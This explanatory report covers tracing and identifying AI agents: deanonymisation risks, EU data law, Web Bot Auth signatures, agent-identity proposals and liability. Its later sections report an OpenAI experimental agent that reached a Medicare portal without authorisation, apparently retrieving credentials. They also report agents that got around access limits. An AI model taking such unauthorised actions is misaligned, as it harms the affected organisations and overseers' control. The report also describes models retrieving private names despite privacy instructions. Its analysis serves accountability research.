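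Simple rules for detecting bots can also harm human users. To remove bots from their Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues dropped every account that averaged more than 24 comments a day or had a name ending in "bot". This does no harm in a study, but a site that banned accounts by the same rules would lose its most active commenters and people whose usernames end in a surname such as Talbot.

### What European law protects

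EU data protection law covers information about any identifiable person, so using a pseudonym doesn't by itself remove someone's protection. The leading recent case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. An EU body, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the board replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. It then passed comments to a third party.

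The EU Court of Justice ruled on September 4, 2025, that a person's opinions are information about that person. But pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who receives it. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) adds that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, so pseudonymising the data later doesn't remove that duty. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies, uses identical definitions.

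Suppose a provider sends an investigator a session number without a name. The session is personal data for the provider if the provider can link the number to an individual customer, but it may not be personal data for the investigator, who can't make that link. If the provider also sends the prompts, the session may become personal data for the investigator too, because the investigator could use an agent to search for the writer. As such searches become cheaper and more reliable, it gets harder to argue that nobody could reasonably identify the writer of a long pseudonymous history.

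Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they can then ask for human review and contest the result. An extra captcha would hardly count as a serious effect, but closing an account that someone earns a living from might. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a security company's bot score might count if a website closes accounts whenever the score is high.

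In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 and the definition of personal data, so anyone designing a tracing system should check the text in force.

Limits on companies may not restrain governments. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reports that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyze huge amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. It also reports that the UK government exempts its agencies from many of the rules it sets for others.

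### Can tracing be narrower?

Supporters of tracing can reply that an investigator doesn't need to read everyone's prompts or know everyone's name. In the canary protocol, for example, the provider searches a short period of its own logs and reports only the matching sessions. Deletion rules and outside audits could limit the search further. These measures help with some of the four privacy problems much more than with others.

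| Measure | Unmasking people | Longer logs | Identity documents | People treated as bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search inside the provider | Helps, because investigators see only reported accounts | No help, because the search needs logs | No help | No help |
| Short time window | Helps, because fewer innocent sessions can match | No help unless the provider deletes the rest | No help | No help |
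| Prompt deletion | Helps, because less history remains to compare | Helps most | Limits what thieves can steal, but people must still show documents | Helps if old bot scores are deleted too |
| Outside audit | Helps if it deters staff from misusing searches | Can confirm that deletion happened | Can confirm that deletion happened | Helps if auditors measure errors for different groups |

Searching inside the provider still exposes some innocent customers. In the earlier example with 10,000 sessions, the search listed between about 23 and 1,060 innocent ones, depending on how strict the rule was. If the provider gave the whole list to an investigator, all those customers would lose some privacy over one complaint. The provider could reduce this harm by having its own staff check the list first and requiring a court order before releasing a name.

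Short windows and deletion work well together. When a complaint arrives, the provider could preserve only the relevant ten-minute window, about 0.02% of a 30-day log, and delete everything else on schedule. This would not help victims who complain after the deletion date, which can easily happen. On DseWiki, nobody reported the agents until months later.

Auditors would have to check what searchers looked at as well as what they reported. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the models often withheld the person's name, but in 37% of those cases they had already retrieved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the correct name, yet its searches turned up the person's name for 62% of the interviews. A provider's staff could likewise read hundreds of private conversations and then send an investigator a short, careful answer. The audit record also needs protection, since it lists the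 people somebody has searched for.

None of these measures limits an outsider who works from public posts. Some AI companies' models may refuse to help. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* reports that GPT-5 Pro and Claude declined to identify the owner of a gaming profile, while DeepSeek and Manus tried and failed. But Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a patient attacker, because summarising posts, searching and ranking each look harmless on their own. Two of the five best setups in Wen and Li's test used models that anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring them.

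Websites could make such attacks harder by limiting bulk downloads of posts, though the volunteers who found OpenAI's agents on other sites relied on similar public records. People can also protect themselves with software, described in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026), that rewrites an account's whole history so that its posts are harder to link to their author. An operator could use the same software to make the posts of a hundred agents harder to trace.

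## Would signed or registered identities make tracing unnecessary?

Investigators have to rely on clues such as writing style and payments because most agents carry no proof of who sent them. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare first published in May 2025, supplies some of that proof when an agent visits a website. It works in four steps:

1. The company that runs the agent service creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
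2. When the agent requests a web page, the service signs parts of the request with the private key. It adds the signature, an expiry time and the domain where the public key can be found.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. The website decides whether to allow, slow down or block the request.

*ChatGPT agent's user-agent* (Willison, 2025) describes a signed request that ChatGPT's agent made when Willison sent it to a page on his own site. The user-agent header described an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. Another header pointed to chatgpt.com, where OpenAI publishes its public key, so Willison could check that the request came from OpenAI's service. The scanners that copied the name of Anthropic's crawler could not have produced a signature like this without stealing a private key.

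The signature in Willison's example was valid for an hour and covered the site's domain, the type of request and the page's path, but not any text that an agent might submit. If the service sent an abusive comment with this kind of signature, the signature would show that the service had sent something to the comment page, but the site could have altered the words afterwards. The protocol lets services sign the content too, but doesn't require it.

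A signature also doesn't identify the customer. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the protocol, that a valid signature proves only that the holder of the published key signed the request, not who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. As with a fingerprint match, only OpenAI's account records could show which customer sent the agent. Nor does the signature prove that a language model was involved, because a scripted program can use an agent's authenticated identity (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026).

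Cloudflare now offers websites a way to tell customers of the same agent apart. According to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), a site can use a Hashed User ID to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses that agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, usually in a way that is hard to reverse. Such a code could show the site that ten visits came from one account, but it would not give the site a name. The agent service might be able to look up the exact code in its records.

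### Which agents sign their requests?

Several large companies have adopted the protocol, but some sign only part of their traffic. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google calls its implementation experimental, signs a subset of requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default. Amazon signs its agent service's browser traffic with a single key but plans separate keys for each customer, which would help sites tell customers apart. Visa and Mastercard have worked with Cloudflare to build agent payment systems on the same protocol.

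Meta began signing some requests from Muse, its personal agent, around October 12, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Jérôme Segura of the security company DataDome, who noticed the change, still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta. No reliable figure exists for the share of all agent traffic that is signed.

Forgeries are harder to recognise when an operator signs only some of its agent's requests. Google does this, so an unsigned request in the name of Google's agent may be genuine. If Google signed every request, a site could reject any unsigned one.

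### Proposals that would identify more than the service

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, should have its own identifier. People who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as whom to contact if it malfunctions. A victim could report the exact session to a provider, which would not need to search thousands of sessions for planted text. But agents can create other agents to do part of a task, so the issuer would have to decide whether each of these gets its own identifier and how to link it to the original agent's.

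Other proposals tie an agent to its operator. *MAGIQ* (2026) describes a system in which a user registers an agent with its device and network address. The registry provider checks the user's signatures, records whose agent it is, and signs the record. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds a biometric check of the operator and a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the registered code. The biometric check makes a stolen key less useful, but it can't stop an operator from passing the check and then following someone else's orders.

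*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through registered legal entities called A-corps. Someone dealing with an agent would check its credentials much as a bank checks a company's registration before lending to it. A victim would then have an entity to sue even if nobody knew who had written the agent's instructions. But the entity might have no money, and a company registration doesn't always reveal the real owner.

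Model providers can also check their customers' identities before giving them access. In April 2025, OpenAI began checking government identity documents for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its API. Such checks make the provider's logs more useful because they link an account to a person who showed a document. They do not reveal who wrote the prompts if that person resells access.

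A blockchain registry doesn't need a company to run it. Under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, anyone can register an agent by creating a unique token that points to a public description of the agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that none of the agent standards it discusses, including ERC-8004, guarantees that registered agents are distinct entities. One operator can therefore register a hundred agents and present them as independent.

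Personhood credentials let people prove that they are human without giving their names. In the version that Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, an issuer gives each person only one credential, and the person appears under a different pseudonym on each site. This would limit Sybil accounts, since someone who wanted 100 accounts on one site would need credentials from 100 people. It would not stop credential holders from handing their accounts to agents.

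| Identity | Who issues it | Who can read it | If someone steals or borrows the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | The company that runs the agent service | Any site the agent visits | Sites blame the service for the thief's requests |
| Instance identifier | The company that deploys the agent | People and services that deal with the agent | A report leads to the wrong session |
| Registered operator, as in MAGIQ | The provider of the registry | The provider, and agents that receive the signed record | The record leads to the registered user |
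| Customer identity check | The model provider, or a company it hires | The provider, and investigators with a legal order | The log leads to the verified customer |
| ERC-8004 entry | A public program on the blockchain, for anyone who pays the network's fee | Everyone | A thief can take over the entry or transfer it |
| Personhood credential | A government or another trusted organisation | Sites see a pseudonym and proof that a person holds the credential | An agent or another person passes as its owner |

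Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key, so the service it belongs to can only remove it from its published list of keys. A website that saves the list for a day, as in an example in the draft, could keep accepting the thief's signatures for up to a day after the removal.

### Why would a criminal register?

Someone planning an attack has little reason to register an agent, and the protocol does not require it. Meunier and Major write that it "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". If sites block a criminal who does sign, the criminal can register a new domain and publish a new key there.

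Supporters can reply that websites are free to limit unsigned traffic, and that the draft allows a site to refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, advises public services and businesses to apply the rule "No signature, no entry" to agents that identify themselves as software. Such a rule could work well for an interface that only programs use, or for a shop that accepts agent payments only through a signed system.

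Blocking unsigned requests works less well on ordinary web pages, because people's browsers don't sign requests either. A site that blocked every unsigned visitor would lose its human audience, so it still needs fingerprinting, which signatures were supposed to replace, to work out which of those visitors are programs. Segura made the same point about Meta's agents, although his company sells fingerprinting methods.

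Loosemore accepts that an agent working in a customer's browser may look just like the customer. He therefore recommends safeguards on important actions for every visitor, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the account holder and a way to undo mistakes. These safeguards reduce the harm an unidentified agent can do, but they don't help anyone find its operator.

Signatures are more useful when the operator meant no harm. OpenAI had no evident plan to disguise the agents that filled DseWiki with posts. If its research systems had signed their requests and the wiki had kept the signatures, the researchers could have identified the company without weighing network addresses and suggestive usernames. But companies choose which of their systems sign, and they may not think to include internal tests that are not supposed to reach the public web.

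### Small developers and anonymous users

If criminals can easily create new signing identities, websites have good reason to distrust unfamiliar ones, which will hurt honest newcomers. A small developer needs only a domain and a key to use the protocol, but recognition is harder to get. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's programme for trusted bots and agents requires an application and a minimum volume of traffic, and removes agents that become inactive. A student's agent that visits 20 sites a week could have a valid signature and still not qualify.

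Cloudflare has reason to ask for more than a signature, since a bot with a proven identity can still behave badly. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced a system to check whether the bots it has verified keep following websites' rules. An agent that makes very few requests is difficult to judge, so some disadvantage for small developers may be unavoidable.

Agents running open-weight models can use Web Bot Auth too, because the software that sends the request, rather than the model, signs it. A person who runs such a model at home can sign with their own domain. This may expose them more than a ChatGPT customer, who shares a signature with millions of others, because a personal domain used by one agent links all of its visits. Identity checks by model providers would not cover this person. If websites admitted only agents from well-known services, honest users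 of open models would have to switch to those services or hide that they were using an agent.

Agents can reveal a lot about the people who use them. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of visits to airline websites would show much less. Flanagan worries that identifiers designed to build trust in agents will let different services connect one person's activities. The Hashed User ID would create this risk if an agent service gave every site the same code for a user.

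*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to limit bots without identifying them. An organisation called an anchor checks that a bot's operator meets its policy, for example by being a registered company or paying $100, and gives the bot an endorsement. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to convince a website that it holds a valid endorsement. In return, the bot receives a credential for a limited number of requests. The site learns which anchor endorsed the bot, but not which bot it is.

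Suppose an anchor charges $100 per endorsement and a site allows 1,000 requests a day per credential. A spammer who wants to send 50,000 requests a day would need 50 endorsements, costing $5,000. If the anchor charged $1, the same traffic would cost $50. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that cheap registration would let one bot collect many credentials.

The design is meant to prevent tracing. Neither the site nor the anchor can tell from the credential which customer made a request, so a victim who complained to the anchor couldn't find out who it was. A site also can't use the credential to ban a particular bot. This suits a site whose main concern is being overloaded, but not one where a single message can do serious harm.

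sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare article, describes a wider trade-off in which a system for limiting traffic can be decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but only two of these at once. Anonymous bot credentials seem to fit this pattern. They preserve anonymity and hold bots to a limit, but they work best if most sites rely on a small number of anchors, which would then have considerable power over who can run an agent.

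### Standards and government work in 2026

Web Bot Auth is already in use, but its specification is still a draft. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft on September 1, 2026. The draft will expire on March 5, 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it.

The IETF's work on connecting agents to their owners is less advanced. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a draft called AIMS, whose credentials would link an agent to a person or organisation and record who delegated the task. The draft was an individual submission that no working group had adopted. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, participants held an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition on November 5 to take similar ideas to standards bodies, but did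 not name its members.

In the United States, NIST published a concept paper in February about a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since released a summary of the comments, and on October 27 it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in a series on agent identity. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

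In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A government agency can require its staff to register their agents, but the IETF draft leaves the decision to sign with whoever runs the agent, so it would not oblige an anonymous operator to identify themselves.

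## What decisions can rest on an attribution?

An operator who never signs a request or registers an agent may still leave enough evidence for someone to identify them, but there is always some chance that the identification is wrong. How much error is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Wrongly slowing down a forum member's posts does little harm compared with convicting an innocent person.

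The same evidence can be enough for one decision and too weak for another, because the required probability depends on how much good or harm acting could do. Suppose an attribution has a probability p of being right, acting on a correct one does good B, and acting on a wrong one does harm H. Acting is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that p must exceed H ÷ (B + H). If wrongly slowing an account does a quarter as much harm as rightly slowing one does good, the threshold is 20%. If wrongly suspending an account does four times as much harm as rightly suspending one does good, the threshold is 80%. In the earlier search of 10,000 accounts, a link between two accounts had a 77% chance of being real, which would justify slowing the accounts but not suspending them. Nobody can measure B and H exactly, so any threshold used in practice is an estimate.

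The table lists seven decisions, starting with those where a mistake usually does least harm.

| Decision | What the decision-maker must know | Standard of proof | What the accused can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or warn an account | Whether a program runs it, or whether it belongs to a suspicious cluster | Reasonable suspicion, as the site defines it | Pass another check or write to the site |
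| Suspend an account | Whether it broke the rules, alone or as part of a cluster | The company's own terms | Complain to the company, and in the EU often to an independent body |
| Withhold money | Whether several accounts share a controller | The contract or the payer's published rules | Appeal to the payer, then sue |
| Name a company in public | Which organisation deployed the agent | None in advance | Reply, or sue if defamation law allows it |
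| Claim damages | Which organisation is legally responsible, and for what harm | More likely than not | Contest the evidence in court and appeal |
| Impose sanctions | Which person, company or government was behind the act | Varies, but EU courts require a "sufficiently solid factual basis" | Ask to come off the list, or go to court |
| Prosecute | Who committed the offence, and usually with what intent | Beyond reasonable doubt | Stand trial and appeal |

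The second column omits the model behind an agent because identifying the model rarely justifies a decision by itself. Investigators mainly use it to work out which provider to ask. The paying account matters most to the provider, which can suspend it without knowing who is behind it. A victim who wants damages needs to identify a person or company to sue.

Some decisions are easier to challenge than others. The EU's Digital Services Act requires social networks and other online platforms to give reasons for a suspension, and bars them from leaving complaints entirely to software. A business that loses access to a language model would probably have to rely on its contract instead. A company wrongly named in public may also have little recourse. In Australia, most companies with ten or more employees can't sue for defamation, and they must prove malice to win a claim for injurious falsehood.

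In a criminal case, even a near-certain cluster is only part of the proof, as in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov.

### Probability and confidence

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that attribution is a matter of degree and divided the work into three levels. At the tactical level, investigators try to work out how an intrusion happened; at the operational level, what the whole attack looked like and what kind of attacker could have carried it out; and at the strategic level, who is responsible and why. For example, an investigator can be sure that two break-ins used the same server but unsure who rented it.

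Security companies often use names that keep these findings separate. Mandiant, for example, labels a new cluster of activity "UNC" (for "uncategorised") followed by a number. Its analysts can then publish what they know about the cluster without naming a government or a gang.

American intelligence agencies also separate probability from confidence. Under their analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. For example, an analyst who has tested a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%.

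A 2018 guide to cyber attribution from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines confidence in more legal terms. High confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. When Anthropic expressed high confidence that three Chinese companies had copied Claude, it did not say which meaning, if either, it was using.

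Cable and colleagues were more cautious in one of their conclusions about OpenAI's agents, writing that their evidence "is consistent with, but does not prove" the idea that the agents learned to get around restrictions during training. This wording is honest, but it gives readers little sense of how likely that is, because the same evidence could be consistent with several other explanations.

### How Australia came to name OpenAI

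On September 23, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. He said the agent had read public and non-public files, and that a forensic investigation was under way to find out which other systems it had affected (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

OpenAI had reported the agent, so the government did not have to trace it. Officials knew who was responsible before they knew exactly what had happened, which reversed the usual order of an investigation.

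Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

- **June 18** (June 19 in Australia): An experimental agent, asked to research medical spending, got into the portal after failing to reach non-public data at another agency.
- **August 12**: By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident.
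- **September 10**: OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- **September 11**: Staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check.
- **September 15**: The agency confirmed that the vulnerability existed.
- **September 22**: The agency first contacted OpenAI for details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

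OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", but his government's agencies caused some of the later delay.

OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and apologised. OpenAI's account covered four systems and said the agents had not accessed individual records on any of them.

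OpenAI's admission settles who ran the agents, but it is less reliable about what they did. In the September 10 email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI wrote in its later public post that the model had retrieved credentials and internal files. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Either way, an operator's first report can be wrong or incomplete, even when the operator has the logs and has already accepted responsibility.

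Outsiders also disputed whether the access was a hack. The security news site The Record examined archived copies of the portal and found that the portal's own code sent guests' queries to a server that required no login. The Record suggested that the files the agent wrote may have been chart images, which the portal created whenever someone requested a chart. The analysis predates OpenAI's post, so it doesn't explain the company's statement that the model ran commands and retrieved credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs by early October, so outsiders couldn't resolve the disagreement.

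The consequences so far have been political. The Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. By then Prime Minister Albanese was calling the company "very constructive", according to a paraphrase in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

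On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but withheld the review. It also promised an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

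### Who has to report an incident or label a bot?

One of the 18 recommendations was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another was to consider protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, which might encourage reports of cases that no victim has noticed. Neither recommendation creates a duty yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review has no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

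Other places already have rules, though they cover different companies and different events.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
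| New York's RAISE Act | Due to start on January 1, 2027 | Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, disclosure to users | Applies since August 2026 | Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| California's bot law | In effect since July 2019 | Nobody may use an undisclosed bot to deceive people in California into a purchase or a vote |
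| China's labelling rules | In effect since September 2025 | AI services must label generated content, and put the provider's name or code in a file's metadata |

These duties might not have covered the Medicare incident. Most of California's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and reading statistics causes none of these. The EU's voluntary code of practice for powerful models, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. But the code might not cover an unreleased experimental model, and a break-in at an Australian agency might not concern the EU.

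Under the EU, California and New York rules, incident reports also go to public authorities, and there is no general duty to tell the victim. The owner of a small wiki could therefore not know about an incident that a regulator already knew about.

Labels help even less with attribution. The labels required by the EU and California can show that a program is speaking without showing who runs it. China requires metadata that names the provider, so an investigator would know where to send a request, but people can strip metadata from a file, and text pasted into a forum has none.

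Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's November report on the signing, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the document sets no deadlines. A company that signs can therefore decide how quickly to raise an alert.

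### Who can get a model provider's records?

If the operator doesn't come forward, an investigator may need the provider's logs. Anyone can ask a provider to look into abuse, and the provider can then search its records and suspend an account without telling the complainant who holds it. An investigator normally needs legal authority to get the account holder's name.

American law matters most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets different requirements for different records:

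- A subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, can obtain a customer's name, address and payment details.
- A court order can obtain other records about an account, such as who it communicated with, if specific facts show that they are relevant to a criminal investigation.
- Police normally get a search warrant for the text of messages, which requires probable cause to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

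Congress wrote the Act for email and stored files, so lawyers can dispute how well it fits conversations with a model. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its policy and asks for a warrant before handing over what a user wrote. American authorities can also order a provider covered by the Act to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the order once. This helps when a provider would otherwise delete its logs after 30 days.

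A private victim has fewer powers. The Act generally stops the providers it covers from giving message contents to private litigants, but it does not protect a customer's name in the same way. The victim can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to identify the defendant.

Foreign police traditionally send such requests through their own government to the American one, which can take months. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States make agreements with other countries that allow a faster route. Under one that took effect in January 2024, Australian authorities can send orders directly to American companies in investigations of serious crimes. They cannot use it to target Americans or anyone in the United States, so an investigation of an American operator would still have to use the slower route. Since August 2026, authorities within the EU have been able to send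 orders directly to service providers in other member states, which normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.

A search for planted text fits these procedures poorly because the investigator has no account to name. In 2023, Colorado's supreme court considered a comparable warrant, in which police asked Google who had searched for the address of a house before someone set fire to it. The court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide that such warrants were generally lawful.

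### Protecting critics

A government could misuse the same kind of search. Suppose an anonymous account accuses a minister of corruption, and the government tells a model provider that a foreign bot network is responsible. If the writer used a chatbot to polish the post, the provider's search for its wording could identify the writer, who might be a journalist or an official.

Chocron and colleagues would allow requests only from approved bodies, such as police forces, platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies. The provider would check who was asking and whether the request had a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests, and keep a record for auditors. This would deter casual misuse, but a police force in an authoritarian state might easily qualify as an approved body.

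They also assume that the provider keeps each request secret from the operator. Secrecy stops a criminal from destroying evidence, but it also prevents a wrongly targeted critic from objecting. It would be better to keep the search secret for a limited time and notify the account's owner before releasing a name, unless a judge finds that notice would endanger someone.

American courts already use a similar safeguard in lawsuits against anonymous speakers. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements at issue and produce enough evidence to support the claim. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case against the poster's right to speak anonymously. For agents, a court could also require evidence of a harm such as fraud or a break-in, so that a claim that somebody used a bot to criticise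 the government would not be enough. Foreign governments also may not use orders under the CLOUD Act to infringe freedom of speech, but this protects a critic only if somebody notices the purpose of an order and challenges it.

### Who answers for an act that nobody ordered?

OpenAI says the Medicare agent was looking for spending figures for skin medicines in Victoria, had trouble finding them, and took actions the company had not authorised. People disagree about whether that should reduce the company's responsibility.

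One view is that whoever deploys an agent should answer for what it does. Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that the word "rogue" shifts blame from a company to its software, and that OpenAI could have told its agents not to hack. He also infers that the company wanted to see whether they would hack, but his evidence doesn't establish this, because a company could omit such an instruction through carelessness. His main argument does not depend on that inference. The company chose to run the agents, benefited from the results and was in the best position to contain them, while the victim had no way to inspect them.

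The alternative is to hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen or prevented. Its supporters can point out that strict liability punishes a careful operator as heavily as a careless one. The operator may also have had less control over the act than a stranger who caused the harm through prompt injection.

Current law mixes the two approaches. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that a chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about refunds, and held the airline liable for failing to take reasonable care to make the advice accurate.

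The EU's new product liability rules come closer to strict liability. They cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. The rules would not have helped Services Australia, because they compensate only individuals and because OpenAI had not put its experimental model on the market.

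If a decision depends on what an operator could have foreseen, the dates of earlier incidents matter. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company could not have learned from that attack before the Medicare incident in June. However, Cable and colleagues found similar agents getting around access limits as early as March 6. If those agents belonged to OpenAI and its staff had noticed them, the company would have a harder time calling the Medicare incident unforeseeable. Only OpenAI's internal records could show what its staff knew.

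Criminal law usually requires more than foresight. Under Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, a person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare access when it happened. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to close this gap, saying there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

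The review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be liable if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to find an employee who intended the break-in, but they would have to show which precautions were reasonable. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

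As described, the offence focuses on developers, who are often not the operators. In June, OpenAI was both developer and operator. But the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that wrote an attack on Scott Shambaugh, used models that other companies had made. That operator might fall outside the offence, while a company whose model wrote the attack could have to prove what it had done to prevent it.
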